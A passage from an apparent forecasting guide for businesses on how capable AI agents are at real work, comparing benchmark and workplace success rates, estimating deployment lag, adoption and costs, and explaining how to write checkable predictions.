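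GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, gives a much more favourable picture. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, one of which is to write a report to a police chief on buying new duty rifles. Expert graders compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and rate it as better, equally good or worse.

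At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year. These scores are over a year old and are a poor guide to the newest models. They are still useful for comparing the tests, because the Remote Labor Index results came only a month or two later, when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects.

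Both tests use paid work and human graders, so the difference more likely comes from how much the model has to find out or do for itself. In GDPval, the model receives the brief, the data and the formatting rules together and delivers a document. Transformer reports that models did less well in occupations that depend on building up connections over time or on working out what a client wants. A company whose work arrives as complete written requests can therefore expect results closer to GDPval's, while one whose staff spend half the job working out what the customer needs should expect much weaker results.

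### What OpenAI and Google measured at work

A workplace series is a set of success rates, repeated over time, on tasks drawn from an organisation's real work. OpenAI has published the most detailed one so far. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
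| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied at least as much with the kind of work. The rates below cover 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure, and iXBT reports the rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

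| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Agents do best on software benchmarks, yet writing code for OpenAI's serving systems is at the bottom of the list. This may be partly because monitoring jobs are shorter. Serving code also has to fit a large existing system, and a small fault can affect every user. A manager therefore can't tell much about how well an agent will do a job from knowing that it is "software" or "administration".

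In a September post, OpenAI explained that an AI agent classified the outcome of each task and that the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only unaided successes, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its methodology, so the two series can't be joined.

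Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

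Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

### A rough fit to OpenAI's figures

Two bands are just enough to fit a logistic curve for each month, as METR does for each model. The result is only an illustration, because a two-parameter curve always passes exactly through two points, leaving no data to test the fit.

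The calculation uses the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 hours for the shorter and 5.7 for the longer, which are one doubling apart. In March, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) were −1.21 in the shorter band and −1.90 in the longer, so the steepness b is 0.69 per doubling. A 50% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches 1.74 doublings (1.21/0.69) below 2.8 hours, at about 51 minutes. The 80% horizon is another 2.0 doublings (ln 4/0.69) lower.

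| | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steepness b | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grew. If both trends are real, agents at OpenAI are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

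However, the four success rates OpenAI reported are also consistent with much faster growth in the 80% horizon. Sixteen minutes is less than a seventh as long as the shortest task in either band, so the estimate depends heavily on the steepness of the curve. If the true steepness was 0.58 in both months, the curves would predict success rates of 22% and 14% in March, and 47% and 34% in October, all within two points of what OpenAI reported. But the 80% horizon would have risen from 7 minutes to 28, doubling every three and a half months.

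Fithian's results on METR's data also partly support a shared steepness. Success rates on OpenAI's shorter tasks are better evidence than either fit. Naam bases his argument on OpenAI's more detailed series.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam compares the 80% horizon that benchmarks imply with the one that AI companies observe at work. He calculates the benchmark horizon by using the five-point rule to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon. For the workplace horizon, he uses nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, having raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

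By his calculation, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the workplace figures by a factor of more than 100.

He also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, based on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October 2026. A company could allow for a constant gap by waiting a bit longer, but if the workplace trend is slower, the METR trend is the wrong one to extrapolate.

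Some of the gap comes from how researchers measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a factor of ten would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3.3. The benchmark figure in that gap is also partly an extrapolation. METR's latest published 80% horizon, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although this compares a spring model with work done in autumn.

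#### Harder tasks

People delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which can hide progress. Suppose agents succeed on 50% of a department's easy tasks and 10% of its hard ones, and a fifth of the tasks it delegates are hard. The overall success rate is 42%. The agents then improve to 70% and 30%, so staff start delegating three hard tasks for every two easy ones. The overall rate rises only to 46%, though it would have reached 62% with the old mix.

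There is good evidence that delegation has changed. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. That share would also rise if people submitted more tasks of every kind, and most of the research team works for OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, total agent running time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The tasks behind the October figures therefore probably differ a lot from those in March.

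The change could also have made progress look faster because, as The Rundown AI points out, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI's bands already separate tasks by length, so only differences in difficulty within a band could bias the trend. Nobody can tell the direction of that bias without knowing whether tasks of the same length got harder or easier.

#### Graders and faulty requests

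AI grading makes the workplace figures less reliable, but a lenient grader would strengthen Naam's case. If OpenAI's classifier were as generous as the judges on the Remote Labor Index, the true success rates would be lower than reported, and further from the benchmark results. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. A classifier can easily miss these. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also makes the agents look better, since straightforward work is more likely to have a clear outcome.

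Random grading errors, by contrast, can shorten the measured 80% horizon without changing the 50% horizon. Suppose the grader misjudges one in ten successes and one in ten failures. An agent that truly succeeds half the time still scores 50%, because the errors cancel out. But to score 80%, it has to truly succeed 87.5% of the time. With a steepness of 0.58, this halves the measured 80% horizon.

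Impossible requests have an even larger effect. If 15% of tasks can't be done as the researcher asked, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The measured 80% horizon is then too short by a factor of about five, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. Naam's adjustment matters for this reason, and part of the gap at 80% may be due to the instructions and records more than the agents.

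Either problem would slow the trend only if it got worse over time, for instance because researchers gave agents increasingly vague requests. A constant problem shortens the horizon by the same factor every month, so the horizon still grows at the same rate.

#### Growth at the 50% level

The two-band fit puts the doubling time of OpenAI's 50% horizon at about five months, so workplace progress is not always much slower than benchmark progress. Naam's claim concerns the 80% level, which matters more to most businesses but is also the most sensitive to grading errors, faulty requests and the shape of the curve. June to October is also a very short period, about one doubling time on the METR trend.

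OpenAI's figures, Google's figures and the Remote Labor Index all provide good evidence that agents do far worse on real work than METR's horizons suggest. The evidence for a slower trend at 80% reliability is much weaker, but still strong enough that a business shouldn't ignore it.

### A fixed offset or a slower trend

If workplace horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons by a fixed factor, both double at the same pace. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of about 20 months if horizons double every four months. If workplace horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps growing.

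The table extends OpenAI's October figures, as estimated by the separate fits, to the end of December 2028, which is 26.5 months later.

| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed offset: both double every 4 months | 220 hours | 27 hours |
| Slower trends: doubling every 5 and 19 months | 87 hours | 43 minutes |

The two assumptions differ by a factor of 2.5 at the 50% level but by nearly 40 at the 80% level. A manager waiting for agents that finish 80% of day-long jobs would have them around June 2028 with the fixed offset, but not until about the middle of 2034 with the slower trend.

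The slower trends probably can't both continue through the end of 2028. By then, the success curve would be so flat that an agent able to finish half of all two-week jobs would still fail 8% of one-minute ones. That could happen if most failures had nothing to do with a job's length, for example because the agent lacked a password or permission. But companies can fix many such problems, and they have a strong reason to do so once agents can do the rest of the job.

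A doubling time of seven months is a reasonable central assumption for the 80% horizon at work. At that rate, the horizon reaches 3.8 hours, about half a working day, at the end of 2028. The assumption is a judgement between two poorly supported extremes. The estimate applies to an AI company whose researchers are unusually experienced with agents and use them heavily. An ordinary business may start from a shorter horizon, or from a longer one if its work is more routine than building AI models.

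### How to build a workplace series

A company can replace most of these assumptions with its own measurements. It needs a fixed set of past tasks and a consistent way to grade them, and it must repeat the measurements every quarter.

To test an agent on its own work, a company should draw at least 100 jobs at random from those its staff finished in the past year, using tickets, invoices or project records. If managers chose the jobs, they would tend to pick tidy ones. For each job, the company should save the original request and the files available at the time, including any confusing emails. It should also remove the finished work from every folder the agent can search, or the agent may copy the answer. If the company cares about several kinds of work, such as claims and complaints, it should sample each separately.

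A job that depended on phone calls or meetings is difficult to replay. The company can have an employee answer the agent's questions from a prepared sheet of facts, or mark the job as untestable. It should report how many jobs it marked untestable, because an 80% success rate on the testable half of a department's work doesn't measure how well the agent would do on the other half.

**Estimating human time.** A company can use time records where they exist. Otherwise, two people who do this work can separately estimate how long each job takes, before they see the agent's results, and the company can take the geometric mean. Timing staff on 15 or 20 of the jobs will show whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low. These times are for experienced employees, so the resulting horizons will look shorter than METR's even if the agent performs equally well.

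The company should write down what counts as success before the first run. For many jobs, a good rule is whether the responsible employee would send the result to the customer unchanged. Graders should see the agents' work mixed with work by colleagues, without knowing which is which. Including colleagues' work also shows how often people meet the standard, which may be less than 100% of the time. A second person should grade about a fifth of the results to measure how often graders disagree.

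Graders' standards can drift as they get used to good or bad work. A company can detect this by mixing 20 old results into the pile each quarter and checking whether they get the same grades. If it uses an AI grader, it should compare it with human graders every time it changes the grading model, since a new model can raise or lower the measured success rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

The company should rerun the test every quarter, giving the best available agent the same tasks, tools, spending limit and instructions, and no help. It should record separately how many of the failed tasks the agent could have finished after one correction, because OpenAI's experience suggests there will be many. If the company improves the agent's tools or access to company records, it should also run the agent once with the old setup. Otherwise it can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

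The fixed set shows whether agents are improving, but it gradually stops resembling the company's current work. A smaller sample of recent jobs, drawn each quarter, shows how well agents do the work the department handles now. Comparing the two avoids the problem with OpenAI's series, where the effect of better agents can't be separated from the effect of a different mix of tasks.

**Report the sampling error.** For n independent tasks and a success rate p, the standard error is:

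standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. With 400 tasks, the error is half as large. If the 100 tasks are split into four groups of 25, the error within each group is twice as large. If many of the tasks come from the same customer or share a template, the true error is larger than these figures.

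Reusing the same tasks makes changes easier to detect. Suppose a company tests an agent on the same 100 tasks each quarter, and the agent now solves 18 that it failed last quarter but fails six that it solved then, a gain of 12 points. If each quarter's 100 tasks were a fresh sample, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, and the gain could be chance. With the same tasks, only the 24 whose results changed contribute to the error, and the margin is about 9 points.

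Such a series can also test Naam's claim for the company's own work. Suppose the company starts in December 2026 with 100 tasks short enough for the agent to get 80% right. Using a curve with a steepness of 0.58, the predicted success rate after a year is 96% if the horizon doubles every four months and 85% if it doubles every 19 months. The standard error is between two and four percentage points, so by December 2027, a year before the forecast ends, the company should have a fairly good idea of which trend its work is following.

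## From capability to deployment

Even when a company's tests show that an agent can do a job, the company still has to buy the agent, allow it to act and fit it into the way people work. The deployment lag is the time between a system being able to do a kind of work and organisations letting it do that work. "Agents can do this job by December 2028" and "our firm lets agents do this job by December 2028" are therefore separate predictions. A manager who confuses them may cut staff two years before her firm has agents in place to do their work. If she instead judges agents' abilities by how little her firm uses them, she may miss what a competitor could already do with them.

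### A chain of conditional steps

The customs declarations in the earlier example take a clerk about an hour each. If a clerk thoroughly checks every declaration, an agent has to get at least 91% of them right to be worth using. The importer might want to know whether an agent will be preparing most of its declarations by 31 December 2028, with a clerk checking each one. Five things have to happen first, and the forecaster estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

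| Step | What has to be true by the end of 2028 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | Some agent gets at least 91% of the importer's past declarations right | 55% | 55% |
| Available | The importer can buy that agent | 90% | 50% |
| Affordable | The agent costs little enough to run that it saves money | 85% | 42% |
| Authorised | Managers and insurers allow its use | 60% | 25% |
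| Integrated | It works with the firm's shipping records and prepares most declarations | 60% | 15% |

The 55% chance of capability comes from the central assumption that the 80% horizon at work will reach 3.8 hours at the end of 2028. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.58, that means about 92% success on one-hour tasks, just above what the importer needs. Availability is 90% instead of 100% because companies sometimes hold finished models back for months. The other three figures are judgements. Together with availability, they reduce the 55% chance of capability to a 15% chance of deployment.

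The multiplication only works with conditional probabilities. An importer won't authorise an agent that can't do the work, so the overall chance of authorisation is 25%, not 60%. A forecaster who multiplied the overall chances in the last column would count the same obstacles several times and get 0.4% instead of 15%.

The chance of completing the later steps also depends on when a good enough agent appears. If one appears in early 2027, the importer has almost two years to approve and install it, but if one appears in November 2028, it has only a few weeks. Suppose the 55% chance of capability is made up of 25% by the end of 2027 and 30% during 2028. The remaining steps might then have a 45% chance of following in the first case and a 13% chance in the second. The total is still 15%, but a manager who sees an agent pass the test in 2027 should put the chance of deployment at 45%, whereas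 multiplying the last four factors in the table would give her only 28%.

The success rate an agent needs also depends on its running cost. The 91% requirement is based on a running cost of $2 per declaration. At $10, the required rate rises to 96%, and above $15 even a perfect agent would lose money, because the running cost plus the $25 check would exceed the clerk's $40.

Dependence matters even more for a firm with many processes. If each of ten processes has a 15% chance of using an agent by the deadline, and those chances are independent, there is about a 20% chance that none of them will. If all ten need the same missing capability, that chance is about 47%.

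### How many firms use AI

The most frequent adoption figures come from a US Census Bureau survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. A business counts as a user if it used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks, so one employee using a chatbot is enough.

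By that measure, the share of employer businesses using AI rose from about 18% in mid-December 2025 to about 22% in early August 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census data, shows the share reaching 25% by 1 November. If the past year's pace continues, the share will be about 43% at the end of 2028 on a straight line, or about 50% on a logistic curve. Over the same year, METR's 50% horizon rose roughly eightfold, while the share of firms using any AI rose by less than half.

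The wording of the question has changed twice. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question. According to Willison, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025, compared with about 30% in February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the new wording. The share then rose to about 40% by October under that broader wording, which is better evidence of growth. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, compared with 24.6% just before, so the change has had no obvious effect yet.

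Firms predict their own AI adoption fairly well six months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to use AI within six months. Actual use over the corresponding later period ran from 20.6% to 25.0%. For forecasts a few months ahead, these plans are a better guide than any capability trend.

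Agents are a narrower category. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In any single business function, no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents. The importer's 15% should be compared with that last figure, since both concern one kind of work. The comparison suggests that 15% is a reasonable estimate for a demanding process two years from now, though perhaps a little low.

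Survey estimates of AI adoption vary widely. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69% of firms used AI, based on nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Census figure includes many tiny businesses and counts only use in the last two weeks. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so a high adoption rate can coincide with very little use.

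### The price of a completed task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. A business cares about the price of a finished job, which also depends on how many tokens the agent uses and how often it succeeds. Averaged over many tasks, the cost of each success is:

cost per completed task = (n × q + C) / p

Here n is the number of tokens per attempt, q the price per token, C the cost of checking an attempt and p the success rate. Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens per attempt at $5 per million, each check costs $10 and half the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $40. A year later the token price has fallen to $2 per million, but a newer agent works for longer and uses 10 million tokens per attempt. If it succeeds 80% of the time, each completed task costs $37.50. The token price has fallen by 60%, but the cost per completed task has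 fallen by only 6%. Had the success rate stayed at 50%, that cost would have risen to $60.

A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per completed task. If a model costs twice as much per token as the original agent but uses the same number of tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, a completed task costs about $33.

In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, as did one in four at technology companies. Michael Chui of McKinsey, a co-author of the survey, says token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. Most organisations still plan to spend more.

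*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports costs at a mid-sized software company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Developers also submitted about 1.7 times as many pull requests (sets of code changes for colleagues to review), so the tool cost per request rose from under $2 to about $19. The study's main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, which would put the cost of each additional pull request at about $60, not counting review time. That is still cheap compared with an engineer's salary, so the higher spending per task was not necessarily wasteful, but a budget based on falling token prices would have been far too small.

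### Permission to act

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise deployed agents. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

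The median turn lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and better software contributed as well as better models. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but comparing running times with METR's horizons can't show how large the overhang is, because the horizons measure how long the work would take a person.

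The data from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these users work for the company that makes the agent, so an ordinary firm will probably take longer to trust it as much. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% of all actions through the interface appeared to have a human involved in some way.

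A forecast should therefore specify what "authorised" means. A clerk may approve every action, check every finished declaration, or check one declaration in twenty, and the importer could reach the first stage years before the third.

The law sets some of these limits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has moved its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the EU's AI Act lists by purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit. The second applies to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Organisations will have to assign competent people to oversee any high-risk systems they use, and will have to keep those systems' logs.

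The December 2027 date makes a firm less likely to authorise an agent to reject job applicants on its own in the last 13 months of the forecast period. An importer's own customs paperwork isn't on the list, so the estimate for that task needn't change. The EU has already postponed these duties once, so a forecaster should leave some probability for another delay.

### From faster work to finished output

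The best-known early experiment found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR ran it in the first half of 2025, with 16 developers working on 246 of their own tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

That result is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger,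 but the experiment can't show by how much.

People's own estimates are higher. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before, gave the lowest answers of any group.

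He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The study's main estimate attributes a 46% increase to AI, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues in the same months. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% to 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though they probably understate a benefit that grows with experience. The immediate gain on adopting AI was about 12%, and the rest came as developers kept using it.

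This is direct evidence of a deployment lag inside a firm that had a public target and unlimited access to the tools. The age of the software mattered too. AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Reviewers became the bottleneck. Each had about twice as many requests to handle, and the share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal code that becomes hard to maintain two years later.

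Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same kind of bottleneck on a much larger scale. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (versions for others to use). In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

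The study explains the pattern with a production function in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, one stage of production looks like this:

Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, A is the work from the AI-assisted stage, and H is the human effort at the next stage, all starting at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, Y rises to 1.24. Even an infinite A would raise Y only to 1.26. But if the firm also increases its reviewing effort by half, Y reaches 1.80. A business that wants more finished work from agents may therefore gain more from faster checking than from a better model.

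The study doesn't cover software that companies build only for themselves, and other kinds of work may have different bottlenecks. A company that handles insurance claims could have an even tighter bottleneck if a licensed adjuster must sign every decision.

The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The alumni's businesses are hardly typical small firms, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one.

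### Profits and jobs

Financial results have changed less than usage. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Individual gains could be lost to waiting, checking or work that customers don't pay for. Gains could also have grown at firms that already reported some, which would not change the 37% figure.

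Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives as a group expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

Firms' forecasts of job cuts deserve particular caution. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If the ratio of reported to expected cuts stays the same, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

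### Measuring whether the lag is shrinking

The lag can grow even while adoption rises, because capability is rising too. Comparing dates is therefore a better way to measure the lag than tracking adoption. Suppose that in December 2026 the longest jobs a department lets agents do unsupervised would take a person four hours. METR's 80% horizon reached four hours in about May 2026, so the lag is seven months. A year later, the department delegates 16-hour jobs. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it passed 16 hours in January 2027, so the lag has grown to 11 months even though the jobs are four times as long. To keep the lag at seven months, the department would have to delegate 32-hour jobs by December 2027.

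METR's tasks differ from the department's, so the size of this lag means little, but whether it grows or shrinks is informative as long as the method stays the same. Public data would support a finding that the lag is shrinking if releases grew as fast as commits, the share of smaller firms scaling agents rose above the present 22%, or a larger share of firms reported an effect on earnings. Less human review is an ambiguous sign, since reviewers may trust the agents more or may have run out of time. It counts as progress only if customers and auditors don't later find more errors.

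For each process, a company can also record when an agent first reached the required success rate in the company's tests and when agents began doing most of the work. After five or six processes, it can use the gaps between the two dates to replace the guesses for authorisation and integration in its next forecast.

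## Writing a prediction that can be proved wrong

After estimating a probability, a manager still has to word the prediction precisely enough that a colleague who never spoke to her could tell whether it came true. If the wording is loose, she will be tempted to read it generously when the date arrives, and she won't learn whether her method works.

Suppose a company pays a contractor to do jobs that take a person about eight hours each. The company wants to know whether agents could take over some of them, and it tests agents every quarter on a fixed sample of past jobs. Its prediction might read:

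> In the company's December 2027 test, the best agent it can run for $100 or less per job will complete at least 50% of the eight-hour jobs in the fixed sample, to the department's written standard and without human help. The probability of this is 65%. The test report will show whether the prediction was right. If there is no report by 31 March 2028, the prediction is void.

### The parts of a prediction

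The quantity in this example is the share of jobs completed without help. Specifying "without help" matters because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures had needed human help. Counting those tasks as successes would have more than doubled the success rate.

The population is the set of jobs and agents that the prediction covers. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, so an even mix of the two would give 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the rate would rise to 66% without any improvement in the agents. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that some of its gains since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Using a fixed sample of jobs removes this problem. The limit of $100 per job is also part of the population, because an agent with an unlimited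 budget may do better than one the company would pay for.

A prediction with a threshold should specify which published number counts. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected its fitting procedure on 3 March, which lowered the figure to about 12. A prediction that METR would report at least 14 hours by the end of February was therefore correct at the deadline but wrong after the correction a few days later. The simplest rule is to use the central estimate as first published and ignore later corrections. Forecasters who want more certainty can use the lower end of the confidence interval, but for this model that was only 5 hours. Any prediction about METR's results should also specify the task suite.

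"By the end of 2027" can refer to when a company releases a model, when someone tests it or when the result appears. METR warns on its page that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant, and that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. In September 2026 the page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 without a horizon. A prediction about "the best model" may therefore be impossible to check even when one about "the highest horizon METR has published" can be checked.

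Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends using numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and deciding in advance what happens if the source stops. The forecaster has to choose this rule before choosing the probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that METR's horizon passes some threshold and, independently, an 80% chance that METR publishes a result in time. The right probability is 60% if a missing result voids the prediction, and 48% if it counts as a failure.

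Voiding predictions can also bias the record. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its TH1.1 suite, so it is more likely to have nothing to report when progress has been fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and METR always publishes after slow progress but only half the time after fast progress. Predictions of fast progress would then come true in only a third of the cases that can be settled, rather than half. Counting a published lower bound, such as "at least 200 hours", as a success if it is above the threshold helps reduce this bias.

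### The clairvoyance test

A forecaster can quickly check a prediction's wording for gaps by imagining a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper, instrument and technical report. The wording passes if she could say whether the prediction came true without asking what the forecaster meant. Wikipedia's *Talk:Clarity test* traces the idea to the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1988, and adds that the clairvoyant should need no interpretation or judgement.

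A question passes what the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, gives his example of a question that fails: whether the US will decline as a world power. A clairvoyant who knew every future trade figure and troop deployment would still have to ask which of them mattered in judging decline.

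Business questions usually fail because a key term could refer to several different events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the self-driving taxi company Waymo will "expand to London". This could mean a press release, a permit to test cars or the first paying passenger, and those events may be months apart. Similarly, in "Our department will adopt AI agents", "adopt" could mean signing a contract, running a pilot or having agents do most of the work.

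A prediction can pass the clairvoyant test and still measure the wrong thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the official answer was no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A clairvoyant could have predicted that answer, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether a launch had happened. A company that uses an AI grader's verdict to resolve its prediction runs the same risk, because the grader may pass work that a customer would reject.

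### Gartner's two predictions

The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, doubtful business value or weak risk controls. The prediction has a number and a date, which many predictions lack, but even someone who could see the future would need to ask several questions before judging whether it came true.

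She would first need to know what an agentic AI project is. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's view that many vendors sell ordinary chatbots and assistants as agents, a practice called "agent washing", and that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors are real. It isn't clear whether a project that uses a product from one of the other vendors counts. Gartner also describes most current projects as early experiments or proofs of concept. A three-month experiment that ends on schedule, after the company learns that the idea doesn't work, could count as cancelled or as completed.

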